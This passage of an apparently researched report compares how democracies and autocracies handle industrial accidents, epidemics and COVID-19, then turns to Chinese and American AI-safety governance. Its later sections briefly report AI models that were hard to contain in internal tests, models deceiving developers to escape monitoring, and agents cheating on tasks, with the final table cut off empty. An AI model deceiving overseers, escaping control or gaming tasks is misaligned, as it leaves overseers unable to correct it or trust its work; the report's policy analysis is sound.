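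He expected corruption to cause disasters in two ways. People can buy licenses for dangerous work without learning to do it, and officials favor new construction over maintenance because it offers larger bribes. An experiment in India that Fisman and Wang cite supports the first. Applicants with a financial incentive to get a driver's license quickly were able to, probably through bribery, and drivers who had probably paid bribes later did badly on driving tests.

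Yamamura found more disasters where corruption was worse. A one-point improvement on a seven-level corruption scale was associated with about 9 percent fewer disasters on the first measure, after he allowed for worldwide changes from year to year, and about 20 percent fewer on the second. When he used countries' legal origins and religious makeup to isolate the effect of corruption, his estimates were seven to ten times as large as a simpler one. Those larger figures are doubtful, because legal traditions and religion can affect safety in many ways besides through corruption.

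The study does not test regime type. Yamamura compared each country with itself over time, giving each its own constant in the model. He says these constants control for democracy, but they account only for political features that did not change, and South Korea, Poland and many other countries became democracies during the period. If becoming democratic reduced both corruption and accidents, some of the benefit he attributes to honest government may be due to democratization.

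*Predictors of Societal Accident Proneness Across 92 Countries* (2016) combined road deaths, deaths at work and airline safety into a single measure of accident-proneness, because countries that did badly on one tended to do badly on the others. Corruption and education each helped to predict this measure. The link between such different kinds of accident suggests that something general, such as whether people enforce and follow rules, affects them all. *Man-made disasters* (2010), another cross-country study, found that a tendency to evade the law was related to a country's safety record. It also found that safety worsened in the early stages of industrialization and improved once incomes passed a certain level.

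*Dying for Globalization?* (Blanton and Peksen, 2017) examined 137 countries from 1971 to 2012 and found that major industrial accidents were more likely in more globalized economies. Policies that opened a country to trade and investment mattered more than the amount of trade and investment. Blanton and Peksen suggest that governments competing for business weaken their enforcement of safety rules. They studied economic policy, but elected governments and autocracies can both compete in this way.

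Beck studied 105 industrial accidents between 1971 and 2010 that killed at least five people each. Of these, 61 happened in industrializing countries and 44 in developed ones. In the 1970s, accidents killed an average of 17,141 people in industrializing countries and 38 in developed ones. The Henan dam failures account for almost all of this gap. The other nine accidents in industrializing countries that decade killed an average of about 46 people.

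The gap in later decades is more convincing. Excluding Bhopal and Chernobyl, accidents in industrializing countries in the 1980s killed about 156 people on average, four times as many as in developed countries. From 2001 to 2010 the averages were 107 in industrializing countries and 24 in developed ones. These averages measure severity. Beck's counts are a poor guide to frequency because small accidents in poor or closed countries often go unrecorded. He notes that the outside world learned of a series of explosions in Shenzhen in 1993 mostly because people in Hong Kong could see the fires. An earlier database of energy accidents placed more than 70 percent of them in the United States, probably because its compiler relied on sources in English.

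Beck's categories don't distinguish between regime types, since democratic India and autocratic China both count as industrializing. He cites an argument that weak democratic institutions helped sustain the rapid and dangerous industrialization of India, Brazil and Mexico. All three had a disaster in 1984 that killed hundreds or thousands of people. Brazil was then under military rule and one party dominated Mexico, but India had been a democracy for more than three decades. Poverty and weak regulation fit all three cases better than weak democratic institutions do.

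These studies provide fairly consistent evidence that honest administration and wealth reduce the danger of industrial accidents, and democracy may contribute to both. None of them directly tests whether democracies have fewer or less deadly accidents, and they do not show that elections make workplaces safer in countries that are equally rich and well run.

### Autocracies and heavy industry

Regime type may also affect how much dangerous work a country has. Gerring, Gjerløw and Knutsen (2020), in *Regimes and Industrialization*, found that autocracies industrialized more. They used data from up to 185 countries, some of it going back to the early nineteenth century. They compared two otherwise similar autocracies, one of which becomes a democracy and stays one for ten years. Five years after that, the country that remained an autocracy would carry about 49 percent more railway freight,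 and manufacturing's share of its economy would be about 3 percentage points higher. Energy use also rose more under autocracy, but the result for iron and steel was weak and not statistically significant.

They give three reasons for this. Subsidies and tariffs for industry reward the small elites on whom autocrats depend. Autocrats also worry more about wars and uprisings, and factories and railways help supply and move an army. Finally, autocrats can take land for a factory or a dam and suppress the people who object.

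More industry means more accidents even if each workplace is equally safe. Suppose two countries both have one death a year per 10,000 industrial workers. The country with 2 million industrial workers will have 200 deaths a year, and the one with 3 million will have 300. A study that controls for the size of industry, as Yamamura's did, would rate the two as equally safe. This comparison is right for judging inspectors, but if the second country has more industry because of its regime, the comparison leaves out part of the regime's effect on deaths.

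Rich democracies can also reduce accidents at home by moving dangerous work abroad. Beck describes how a German company dismantled its asbestos factory in Hamburg in the late 1970s and rebuilt it in Cape Town, where safety rules and trade unions were weaker. Asbestos deaths among the new workforce would count in South Africa's safety record instead of Germany's, and under apartheid most South Africans could not vote for stricter rules.

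## Epidemics and COVID-19

Most industrial accidents harm people who live or work nearby, but an epidemic can reach other continents within weeks. COVID-19 is the best-documented recent case of a new hazard that spread quickly across borders, as a serious AI failure might. Official death counts are a poor guide to which governments handled it well, because some countries failed to record most of their COVID-19 deaths and some governments probably hid deaths.

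### Epidemics before COVID-19

McMann and Tisch left COVID-19 out of their study because its death toll was still rising when they wrote. Their data came from EM-DAT, which lists 1,490 epidemics between 1900 and 2019. Cholera caused about a third of them, and 59 percent struck sub-Saharan Africa.

McMann and Tisch compared the deaths in each epidemic with the country's score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index a year earlier, controlling for region, population and the share of people living in cities. The predicted toll is about 67 deaths in a country with a score of 0 and about 19 in one with a score of 1, roughly 70 percent fewer. This estimate uses only epidemics since 1963, because data on city populations do not go back to 1900. When they also controlled for public health spending, the difference shrank to about 49 percent and was only weakly significant. This smaller figure may be too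 low, because democracy can itself raise health spending.

Only 43 of the epidemics in the main analysis happened in full democracies, and only six of those killed 100 people or more. McMann and Tisch take this as a sign that democracies stop epidemics from growing, but it also leaves little data on how democracies cope with deadly ones. The median epidemic killed 42 people, and all nine that killed at least 100,000 happened before 1930.

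McMann and Tisch then tested the components of democracy one at a time. Moving from the lowest to the highest score on legislative checks on the executive was associated with about 49 percent fewer deaths. The reduction was about 40 percent for judicial checks and 39 percent for free and fair elections, though the result for elections was only weakly significant. Freedom of expression had no significant effect. McMann and Tisch had expected this because people can also use free expression to resist health measures, whereas Sen considered a free press essential to preventing famine.

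But the evidence that free expression doesn't reduce deaths is weak. The estimate is 18 percent fewer deaths, with a margin of error from about 51 percent fewer to 39 percent more, so the effect could be as large as that of elections. Better reporting of deaths in countries with a free press may also hide some of the benefit.

### Why autocracies seemed to do better

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, autocracies appeared to fare much better than democracies. *The politics of COVID-19* (Landman and Smallman-Raynor, 2023) compared reported deaths up to June 2022 in a selection of 41 democracies and 17 autocracies. The democracies averaged 191 deaths per 100,000 people and the autocracies 52. But the autocracies included Syria, which reported 18 deaths per 100,000, and Afghanistan, which reported 20. Both had been through years of war and tested few people.

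Several factors besides government policy raised reported COVID-19 figures in democracies. The virus reached Europe and North America early, and democracies tend to have older populations. Older people were far more likely to die of the virus. Democracies also tended to test more people and publish more of the results.

*Political regime, data transparency, and COVID-19 death cases* (Annaka, 2021) tried to separate the effect of data transparency on reported deaths from that of regime type, using data from 108 countries up to December 12, 2020. It measured transparency with an index based on how much economic and social data each government had supplied to the World Bank in earlier years. More democratic countries reported more deaths, but transparency was more strongly associated with reported deaths than regime type was. After controlling for transparency, age, income, testing and other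 factors, regime type was no longer significantly associated with reported deaths. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of transparency was associated with about 36 percent more reported deaths.

This is good evidence that the raw comparison was misleading, but it does not rule out that autocracies controlled the virus better than democracies. Annaka also controlled for the number of confirmed infections, so the model mainly compares deaths among countries with similar numbers of recorded cases. It therefore largely leaves out any deaths a government avoided by preventing infections.

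### The gap between official and excess deaths

Excess mortality avoids much of this trouble because it does not depend on the recorded cause of death. It is also harder to falsify. According to a researchers' summary published by the Cato Institute, several independent registers record each death even in a country with weak institutions, so many officials would have to cooperate to hide it. A government can more easily stop publishing the total, as Turkey did.

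In *Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?*, Neumayer and Plümper (2022) tested how honestly governments reported COVID-19 deaths by calculating the monthly gap between excess deaths and official COVID-19 deaths from March 2020 to December 2021. Their more reliable sample covered 93 countries that published total deaths, and a larger sample of 158 included estimates for countries that did not.

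Excess deaths can differ from reported COVID-19 deaths even when a government reports honestly. Overwhelmed hospitals may fail to treat heart attacks, for example, which adds excess deaths that the virus did not directly cause. Lockdowns can lower excess deaths by preventing deaths from flu. Neumayer and Plümper therefore controlled for recorded infections, age, vaccination, income, strictness of restrictions, government effectiveness and time of year.

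In the smaller sample, their estimates imply that the most autocratic countries reported about 4 fewer COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people each month than the most democratic ones, but had about 9 more excess deaths. The gap was therefore 12.7 deaths larger. In a country of 50 million, this comes to 6,350 deaths a month, or about 140,000 over the 22 months. (The paper gives 57,150, which is the total for only nine months.)

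The larger gap in autocracies also appeared in the sample of 158 countries, but the difference in excess deaths was no longer statistically significant. The study therefore provides stronger evidence of undercounting in autocracies than of higher death rates. Controlling for recorded infections may also make autocracies look worse than they were. If a government hides infections, the model predicts too few deaths, and the true number looks unusually high.

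*Regime type and data manipulation*, by Simon Wigley, reached a similar conclusion with three different tests. In up to 197 countries, an increase of 0.1 in V-Dem's electoral democracy score was associated with a ratio of excess to reported deaths about 6 percent lower. Wigley also checked the daily figures for signs of fabrication. Under Benford's law, which many natural sets of numbers follow, 1 is the most common first digit and 9 the rarest. Real daily counts also fluctuate, so a very smooth series is suspicious. More autocratic countries did worse on both tests. However, Benford's law works best when numbers range from very small to very large, so it is less suited to Belarus's figures. Before August 18, 2021, Belarus never reported more than 11 COVID-19 deaths in a day, which is itself hard to believe.

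Governments also undercount deaths because they lack the capacity to count them. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, reported a correlation of 0.69 between state capacity and the accuracy of reported deaths. In Wigley's analysis, democracy accounted for about 12 percent of the explained variation in undercounting, compared with 31 percent for the capacity of health systems. Knutsen and Kolvani, in *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?*, argue that democracy and state capacity reinforce each other, both in preventing deaths and in reporting them. Even an honest government needs laboratories and trained coroners to count deaths accurately, and an autocracy that has both may still withhold the results.

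In post-communist countries, more democratic governments tended to report COVID-19 deaths more completely, but democracy had almost no correlation with excess mortality. Tleshova (2025), in *COVID-19 mortality data and level of democracy in post-communist countries*, compared 17 of these countries in 2020 and 2021. Excess deaths were about five times the reported COVID-19 deaths in Kyrgyzstan, more than four times in Kazakhstan and about 3.5 times in Russia, but only 1.1 times in the Czech Republic. Yet excess mortality was almost the same in Kyrgyzstan and Estonia, at 219 and 220 per 100,000, and higher in democratic Bulgaria (801) than in Russia (749). Across the 17 countries, the correlation of the 2019 democracy score with undercounting works out at −0.77, and with excess deaths at only −0.07.

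Officials in democracies also withheld information. *Limitations of COVID-19 testing and case data for evidence-informed health policy* reports that state officials in Florida told medical examiners to remove causes of death from their lists. *Evaluation of science advice during the COVID-19 pandemic in Sweden* describes municipalities that refused to disclose how many people had died in care homes, and schools that did not tell parents about confirmed infections. But outsiders could challenge the official account in both Florida and Sweden, as they could after Hurricane Maria.

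### Did fewer people die in democracies?

More recent studies mostly find lower excess mortality in democracies, though their explanations differ. *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Martín-Martín, Correa and colleagues, 2024) examined 80 countries in 2020, before vaccines were widely available. Each additional point on a ten-point democracy index was associated with 222 fewer excess deaths per million people, where the average was 923. However, only ten of the 80 countries were authoritarian, because many autocracies do not publish the necessary data.

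Political culture, which covers public support for democracy and its institutions, had the strongest link with deaths. One extra point was associated with 327 fewer deaths per million, compared with 76 for competitive elections. People who trust their institutions may be more willing to follow health advice. Civil liberties, which include free expression, also had a larger estimated effect than elections, the opposite of what McMann and Tisch found in earlier epidemics. Researchers therefore have not settled which part of democracy saves lives in an epidemic.

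*Does Democracy Save Lives?* (2025) also found lower excess mortality in more liberal democracies, after allowing for the tendency of neighboring countries to have similar death rates. In Landman and Smallman-Raynor's data for 155 countries, reported deaths were higher in democracies, but high excess mortality was concentrated in clusters of poor democracies and poor autocracies.

All these studies have dozens of plausible explanations to consider and fewer than 200 countries to compare, so their results can depend on which explanations the researcher includes. To address this, Brown, Dattilo and Rockey (2025), in *Explaining international differences in excess mortality due to Covid-19*, averaged the results of many models with different combinations of variables, giving more weight to models that fit the data well. They also estimated the probability that each variable belongs in the model.

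A study of excess deaths in 162 countries in 2020 estimated the probability that various national characteristics belonged in a model explaining those deaths. When the study included a broad range of characteristics, the probability for the rule of law was close to 100 percent. In a simpler analysis limited to characteristics that change slowly, a country one standard deviation higher on the rule of law had about 24 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people. Government accountability, the measure closest to democracy, had a probability of only 21 percent in the simpler analysis, about what chance would produce. Burchi and Tridico similarly found that control of corruption mattered more for famine than a rating of citizens' voice. A country can also have strong courts and honest officials without competitive politics, as in Singapore, where one party has governed since independence and the COVID-19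 death rate was low.

The effect of the rule of law remained when Brown and colleagues controlled for the restrictions each government had imposed. They suggest that governments differed more in how well they carried out their policies than in which ones they chose. But they averaged the restrictions over the whole year, so a country that locked down early and briefly could have much the same average as one that locked down late, when hospitals were already full.

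The best models in Brown and colleagues' study, which included age, geography and institutions, explained less than half of the variation in excess deaths. McMann and Tisch's main model explained about 8 percent of the variation in earlier epidemics. Regime type alone must therefore leave most of the differences between countries unexplained.

### The first weeks in Wuhan

Doctors in the Chinese city of Wuhan began seeing patients with an unusual pneumonia in December 2019. On December 30, an eye doctor named Li Wenliang warned colleagues in a private online chat. Police summoned him four days later and made him sign a statement admitting that he had spread false rumors. He died of COVID-19 in February.

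After initially concealing the SARS epidemic of 2002–03, China built a national system through which hospitals could report dangerous infections directly. At the beginning of the COVID-19 outbreak, however, cases entered the system only after officials had approved them, according to *Limitations of COVID-19 testing and case data*. Wuhan reported no new cases for much of early and mid-January, while the city and province held their annual political meetings.

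National officials, like local ones, kept quiet. The Associated Press later obtained documents showing that national health officials privately told the provinces on January 14 to prepare for a possible pandemic. The government did not tell the public that the virus was spreading between people until January 20. It sealed off Wuhan three days later, but the city's mayor said about five million people had already left.

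A team led by the epidemiologist Shengjie Lai used a model to estimate the effect of the delay. They found that China would have had about 66 percent fewer cases by the end of February 2020 if it had introduced its controls one week earlier, and about 95 percent fewer if it had introduced them three weeks earlier. A few days matter so much because infections can multiply quickly. If they double every three days, waiting a week multiplies them by about five.

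### Zero-COVID and its end

Once China's leaders decided to stop the virus, they did so very effectively. A study of death registrations found that total mortality in the first three months of 2020 was 56 percent above the expected level in Wuhan but slightly below it in the rest of the country. The government then followed a zero-COVID policy of mass testing, compulsory quarantine and local lockdowns. By June 2022, China had reported about one COVID-19 death per 100,000 people, compared with 306 in the United States.

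China's true death rate was probably higher, but concealment cannot explain most of the difference. At the American rate, China would have had about 4.3 million deaths, far too many to hide from families, hospitals and crematoria for two years. For most of the pandemic, China's autocracy therefore protected its people from the virus better than many democracies did.

China's lockdowns did more harm after the highly infectious Omicron variant arrived. In the spring of 2022, the authorities confined most of Shanghai's 25 million people to their homes for around two months, and some ran short of food or could not get medical care. In November, a fire in an apartment building in Urumqi killed ten people. Many Chinese believed that lockdown barriers had slowed the rescue, and protests spread to cities across the country.

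On December 7 the Chinese government abruptly dropped most of its controls. It was winter, few people had immunity from earlier infection, and only about 40 percent of people over 80 had received a booster. The government had spent heavily on testing and quarantine but had not vaccinated enough of the people most at risk, and it had refused to approve the more effective foreign vaccines for general use.

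Most people in China caught the virus within weeks. At first the government counted only deaths from respiratory failure, and it reported a few dozen in the first month. In mid-January it announced about 60,000 hospital deaths. In 2023, Hong Xiao and colleagues estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in December and January, with a range of 710,000 to 4.43 million. The range was wide because China had not published the necessary mortality data, so they relied on obituaries from three universities and on internet searches related to death.

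The central estimate comes to about 130 deaths per 100,000 people, less than half the rate that the United States had reported by June 2022. At the top of the range, the two rates would be about the same. The sudden exit therefore wasted much of the benefit of zero-COVID, though probably not all of it. A gradual reopening after a campaign to vaccinate the elderly would have saved many lives. Xi Jinping, China's leader, had personally championed zero-COVID, which made it risky for officials to argue in public for a plan to end it.

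### Three democracies

New Zealand also tried to eliminate the virus. It closed its border and locked down in March 2020, and within about three months the virus had stopped spreading within the country. It kept strict border controls until most people had been vaccinated and then relaxed them in stages. By June 2022, it had reported 27 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, and it had fewer deaths from all causes than normal over the first two years of the pandemic.

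Democratic checks did not prevent this quick response. A citizen challenged the lockdown in court, and in August 2020 the High Court ruled that the stay-at-home order was justified but had lacked a proper legal basis for its first nine days. The government had already corrected the order by then. Voters re-elected the government by a wide margin two months later.

Taiwan acted even earlier. It began inspecting passengers from Wuhan on December 31, 2019, the same day a health official read a post on a local internet forum that passed on Li's warning. It had experience from SARS, which had killed dozens of people there in 2003. By June 2022, Taiwan had reported 23 deaths per 100,000 people. Most of these deaths came that spring, because the government had not vaccinated enough older people before Omicron spread. China's government would make the same mistake on a larger scale in December.

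The United States received the same public warnings as other countries in January 2020, but its disease-control agency distributed a faulty test in February, and President Donald Trump played down the danger. States then adopted very different rules, and views of masks and vaccines divided along party lines. Trump lost the November 2020 election, but more Americans died of COVID-19 in 2021 than in 2020. The country's reported death rate up to June 2022 was about 11 times New Zealand's and 13 times Taiwan's.

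Being an island helped New Zealand and Taiwan, and Brown and colleagues found fewer excess deaths in countries with more sea borders. Britain, also an island, still reported 267 deaths per 100,000. These differences among democracies are much larger than the average difference most studies attribute to regime type.

### Speed and unfamiliar danger

The response to COVID-19 offers little support for the claim that autocracies respond faster. McMann and Tisch found that nearly all countries responded quickly to the pandemic, whatever their political institutions. The exceptions were seven countries that had outbreaks in the first months. Kaim and Kubbe (2025), in *Who Is the Master of Disasters?*, did conclude from data on 150 countries that autocracies could mobilize resources quickly, while democracies were more resilient and recovered better. Their measure of resilience includes civic freedom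 and political inclusion, so democracies score higher partly by definition.

How quickly a government responds to a danger depends on how soon it learns of it and how soon it then acts. China's government could close a city of 11 million people overnight, but that power was of little use during the weeks its officials lost by suppressing warnings. The American government learned of the outbreak from abroad and then lost much of February.

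Because the virus was new, earlier assessments of preparedness were also unreliable. The Global Health Security Index, which ranks countries' ability to handle epidemics, placed the United States first in 2019. Brown and colleagues found that countries with better scores on this index had more excess deaths in 2020, other things being equal. Preparation presumably did not cause the additional deaths, and the countries most exposed to epidemics may have prepared more. But laboratories and written plans were not enough where leaders ignored them or the public did not trust the advice.

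### Harm to other countries

The delay in Wuhan harmed people far beyond China. International rules require governments to notify the World Health Organization promptly of outbreaks that could spread abroad, but the organization learned of this one from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health commission. Thailand confirmed the first case outside China on January 13, a week before the Chinese government acknowledged that the virus spread between people. Earlier disclosure would have given other countries more time to prepare, though it might not have prevented a pandemic.

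*Does Democracy Save Lives?* found that when excess mortality rose in one country, it also tended to rise in neighboring countries and then in their neighbors. A government that controls an outbreak therefore also protects people abroad who have no say in choosing it. Elections give leaders little reason to value that protection, and rich democracies acted accordingly when vaccines arrived, buying far more doses than they needed. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

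Other countries can also discourage disclosure by punishing it. In November 2021, scientists in South Africa, a democracy, identified the Omicron variant and reported it to the World Health Organization within days. Britain, the United States and many other countries promptly banned travelers from southern Africa, although Omicron was already spreading elsewhere.

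## How China and the United States have handled AI risk so far

Some American analysts think an AI catastrophe is more likely to start in China than in the United States, and one of the main precedents they cite is China's early secrecy about COVID-19. The two countries build most of the world's most capable AI systems under very different regimes. On V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index for 2025, the United States scored about 0.57, even after a steep fall that year, and China scored about 0.04. Neither country has had an AI catastrophe, so comparing them has to rely on how each has handled other dangers and what precautions each is taking now.

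### The case against China

In a 2023 Foreign Affairs article, *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave three main reasons to worry about China. The first is haste, because China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030 and a country trying to catch up tends to accept more risk than the leader. The second is a record of mishandled crises, in which officials hid bad news from their superiors. The third is censorship, which they say produces "disaster amnesia", in which the public never learns enough about accidents to demand reform.

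Drexel and Kelley think this amnesia helps explain why nearly four in five Chinese respondents to a 2022 Ipsos survey expected AI's benefits to outweigh its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley added that Chinese whistleblowers have essentially no protection and rarely reach the public anyway.

Drexel gave the same three reasons in *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a CNAS report he wrote with Caleb Withers. They wrote that the "outsized likelihood" of AI catastrophes starting in China is perhaps the most underappreciated feature of the risk. Their examples of AI catastrophes include AI-assisted biological attacks, financial meltdowns caused by AI trading, and accidental military strikes.

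Drexel and Kelley's historical cases begin with Chernobyl. To show the dangers of haste, they cite the Great Leap Forward and a rocket that crashed into a Chinese town in 1996, when China was rushing into the commercial satellite business. Their evidence of cover-ups includes SARS, COVID-19 and the spread of HIV through China's blood trade in the 1990s. At least a million people caught the virus from selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions. Local officials suppressed reports for years, and many of them were later promoted.

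### Where the inference is weak

These cases are good evidence that Chinese officials can make a disaster worse by hiding it. They are much weaker evidence of how often disasters start in China, because Drexel and Kelley selected failures and did not compare them with successes or with a similar list of American failures. Drexel and Withers define a catastrophe as an event whose effects are at first "unmanageable or mismanaged". Under that definition, a government that handles accidents badly will have more catastrophes even if it has no more accidents, so frequency and severity are hard to separate.

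Some of Drexel and Kelley's examples do not fit their argument. One of them, the one-child policy, was deliberate and not an accident. After a high-speed train crash near Wenzhou killed 40 people in 2011, the government cut train speeds, and the high-speed network has not had another passenger disaster on that scale, although it is now several times as long. Drexel and Kelley say that reforms after the crash had little effect on public safety. Deaths in Chinese coal mines also fell sharply without a free press. In the United States, public attention does not always produce reform. Drexel and Kelley praise the response to the 2023 derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, but two years later Congress had not passed a rail safety bill.

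Censorship in China is also less complete than the phrase "disaster amnesia" suggests. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* points out that censors regularly fail to prevent national outcries over food safety, corruption and medical malpractice. But it says their real aim is to keep such outcries from becoming a lasting memory of resistance, which partly supports Drexel and Kelley. The survey is harder to interpret. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* argues that decades of upheaval have taught people in China that the system permits no response to disruption except adapting to it, and that foreigners mistake this attitude for enthusiasm. People who feel that way may be quite aware of the risks.

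The most serious gap concerns who builds the most dangerous systems. Suppose ten AI models are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, nine of them American and one Chinese, and the Chinese model is three times as likely to do so as each of the others. The chance that the first catastrophe comes from the Chinese model is then

3 ÷ (9 + 3) = 25 percent.

The Chinese model would have to be nine times as dangerous as each American one for a catastrophe to be equally likely to come from either country. Drexel and Kelley acknowledge that America's lead puts it at high risk of damaging failures, but argue that Chinese developers can copy or steal advanced models and remove their safety features. This concern is reasonable, but it applies to anyone in any country who obtains such a model.

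### What Chinese law requires

China regulated AI services before the United States did, though Drexel and Kelley say much of this regulation only keeps companies obedient and competitive. Rules from 2022 and 2023 require AI services to reflect "socialist core values" and refuse to produce content that "subverts state power". In *Red Lines*, a CNAS report on Chinese AI, Remler (2026) calls the whole system an instrument of political control.

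The same rules nonetheless give the government a lot of power over developers. Before releasing an AI product to the public, a company has to register it, submit documentation and pass a security assessment. Officials can also demand access to training data and the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. The government built this system largely to control speech, but it could use these powers to keep an unsafe model off the market.

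Chinese companies take binding rules seriously. New rules on human-like AI services ban virtual partners and family members for minors, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia Pacific region* reports that some large platforms suspended their role-play features while reviewing them. The courts have been more lenient toward developers. Yablonskaya's (2026) *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* explains that under guidance from the Supreme People's Court, a generative AI provider is liable for harm only if it was at fault. The standard is stricter for AI in physical machines such as robots.

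China has no binding rules aimed specifically at loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it, but it does have official guidance. In September 2026, the national standards committee TC260 published the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* under the direction of China's internet regulator. The *Framework* includes preventing loss of control in one of its five principles. It warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and could develop faster than people can predict or control.

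The framework is voluntary for companies, but the law scholar Wen Yuheng told the television program *News 1+1* (2026) that regulators can use it as a yardstick. The Carnegie Endowment said the previous version might preview technical standards and possibly regulations. Official opinion has varied, though. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI could escape control, but considered this unlikely in the near term and gave it a medium-to-low priority.

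China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, covers AI security incidents, and *AI Safety in China #23* reports on guidelines for classifying AI incidents and grading their seriousness. Since November 2025, companies have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours, a requirement that would cover some AI failures. Under rules from 2021, they must also tell the government about software vulnerabilities before they tell the public.

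These rules get information to the central government quickly, but they let that government decide whether to tell users and other countries. Officials may also fail to follow the rules under pressure. China had an electronic system for reporting infectious diseases before COVID-19, but officials in Wuhan still held back cases.

### Who tests Chinese models

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, calls itself China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up to test advanced models. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that it mainly represents China in international discussions and does not test models itself. It is a network of universities and research institutes, and its exact relationship with the government is unclear. Several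 of its leading experts seem sincerely worried about catastrophic risks, but Singer and colleagues think the government supports the association mostly to gain a place in global discussions.

Some members of the network do test models. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that one of them, the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, added risks from the most advanced models to its safety benchmark in February 2026. Companies sign up for its evaluations by invitation, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Remler complains that the academy's published results are cursory and leave out the companies' names. Customers therefore can't tell which models did badly, and a company with a poor result has less reason to fix the problem.

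Chinese developers publish little about safety. Remler found that the documents Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu release with their models give at best a brief overview of security, while American competitors describe attempts to break their own models' safeguards. He found no Chinese technical paper that mentioned testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, although Chinese rules nominally require protection against this. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, none of the Chinese companies that signed the international safety commitments made in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them. Compliance was also uneven in other countries. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, however, had published a plan for managing severe risks and its test results.

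Remler's most revealing evidence is a test of whether models refuse harmful biology questions. When Chinese companies moved to models that reason step by step, refusal rates fell from 98 to 6 percent at Tencent and from 96 to 7 percent at ByteDance. The rates recovered only after public benchmarks exposed the problem. Remler concludes that developers add safety measures to match published scores. If so, publicity can influence companies in an autocracy, at least when outsiders can download and test their models and publish the results.

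Most of Remler's evidence concerns misuse by criminals, spies and armies, because his subject is the threat to American national security. He says that uncontrolled behavior by AI may not be unique to Chinese systems, and leaves most of that topic to other researchers. His report and the articles by Drexel and his co-authors all come from CNAS, so their assessments are not independent of one another.

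Chinese AI companies changed their safety practices during 2026. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that Zhipu had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, that ByteDance had created a safety department and that Moonshot had restricted the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks. In May, Concordia AI found through its own monitoring that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control was stagnating.

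State media have also published criticism of the companies. In June, Global Times (2026) carried an article by a researcher at a state think tank who wanted leading developers to issue standard safety reports and submit to outside evaluation. He warned of a "Chernobyl moment" for AI, the comparison Drexel and Kelley had used against China.

### American promises and state laws

The American federal government relies mainly on voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before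 they have a common standard. The companies will also hire their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient.

Congress is considering stronger measures but has not agreed on any. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating there. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would not require evaluators to have a license. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. They also objected that it would override some state laws, and Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. The leak let critics attack the proposal before Congress voted on it, but the draft was written by a company it would regulate.

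Some U.S. states have gone further than the federal government. A California law signed in September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and protects employees who report dangers. Developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. These incidents include a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. New York's governor signed a similar law that December, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

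The White House opposes these laws. According to The Ideas Letter, Trump issued an executive order in 2025 aimed at preventing states from regulating AI. The order cannot repeal state laws, but the administration can challenge them in court, and Congress could override them. Supporters of regulation can try in several places under a federal system, though opponents also have several ways to block them.

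China and the United States have different gaps in their oversight of AI. China's government can keep an AI product from the public but has not required developers to show that they can control their most advanced models. California requires developers to disclose their plans but caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is trivial for companies with billions in revenue. Neither country's approach has been tested by a major AI accident.

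### What employees told reporters

In November 2026, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees doubted whether their companies' most powerful internal models could ever be released safely (Mills, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Mills about models that were far more capable than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control even in internal tests. Some employees wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training more powerful ones.

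This is evidence that a catastrophe could start in the United States, because the models that worried these employees belong to American companies. Keeping a model off the market does not make it harmless if it can escape control during testing, and Anthropic made a similar point in its response. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

The report also shows an advantage of openness. Employees could take their fears to a journalist, who could publish them, and the companies had to respond within days. At Davis-Besse, Bhopal and Fukushima, important warnings stayed inside companies or failed to reach the people who needed them. But the advantage is limited, because most of the public cannot judge claims about models they have never seen, and publicity did not oblige either company to stop.

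No comparable report has come out of a Chinese company, but that does not mean employees there are less worried. They would take a greater risk by talking, and a Chinese editor would take a risk by publishing. *AI Safety in China #20* describes a draft AI law by Chinese scholars that would protect whistleblowers, but according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, the scholars' drafts have no legal effect.

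### Companies under the same government

Models from the same country can behave very differently. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on how often AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, cheat on those tasks. Its tests covered 25 scenarios and included these five American models:

| Model | Company | Runs in which it cheated |
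|---|---|---|
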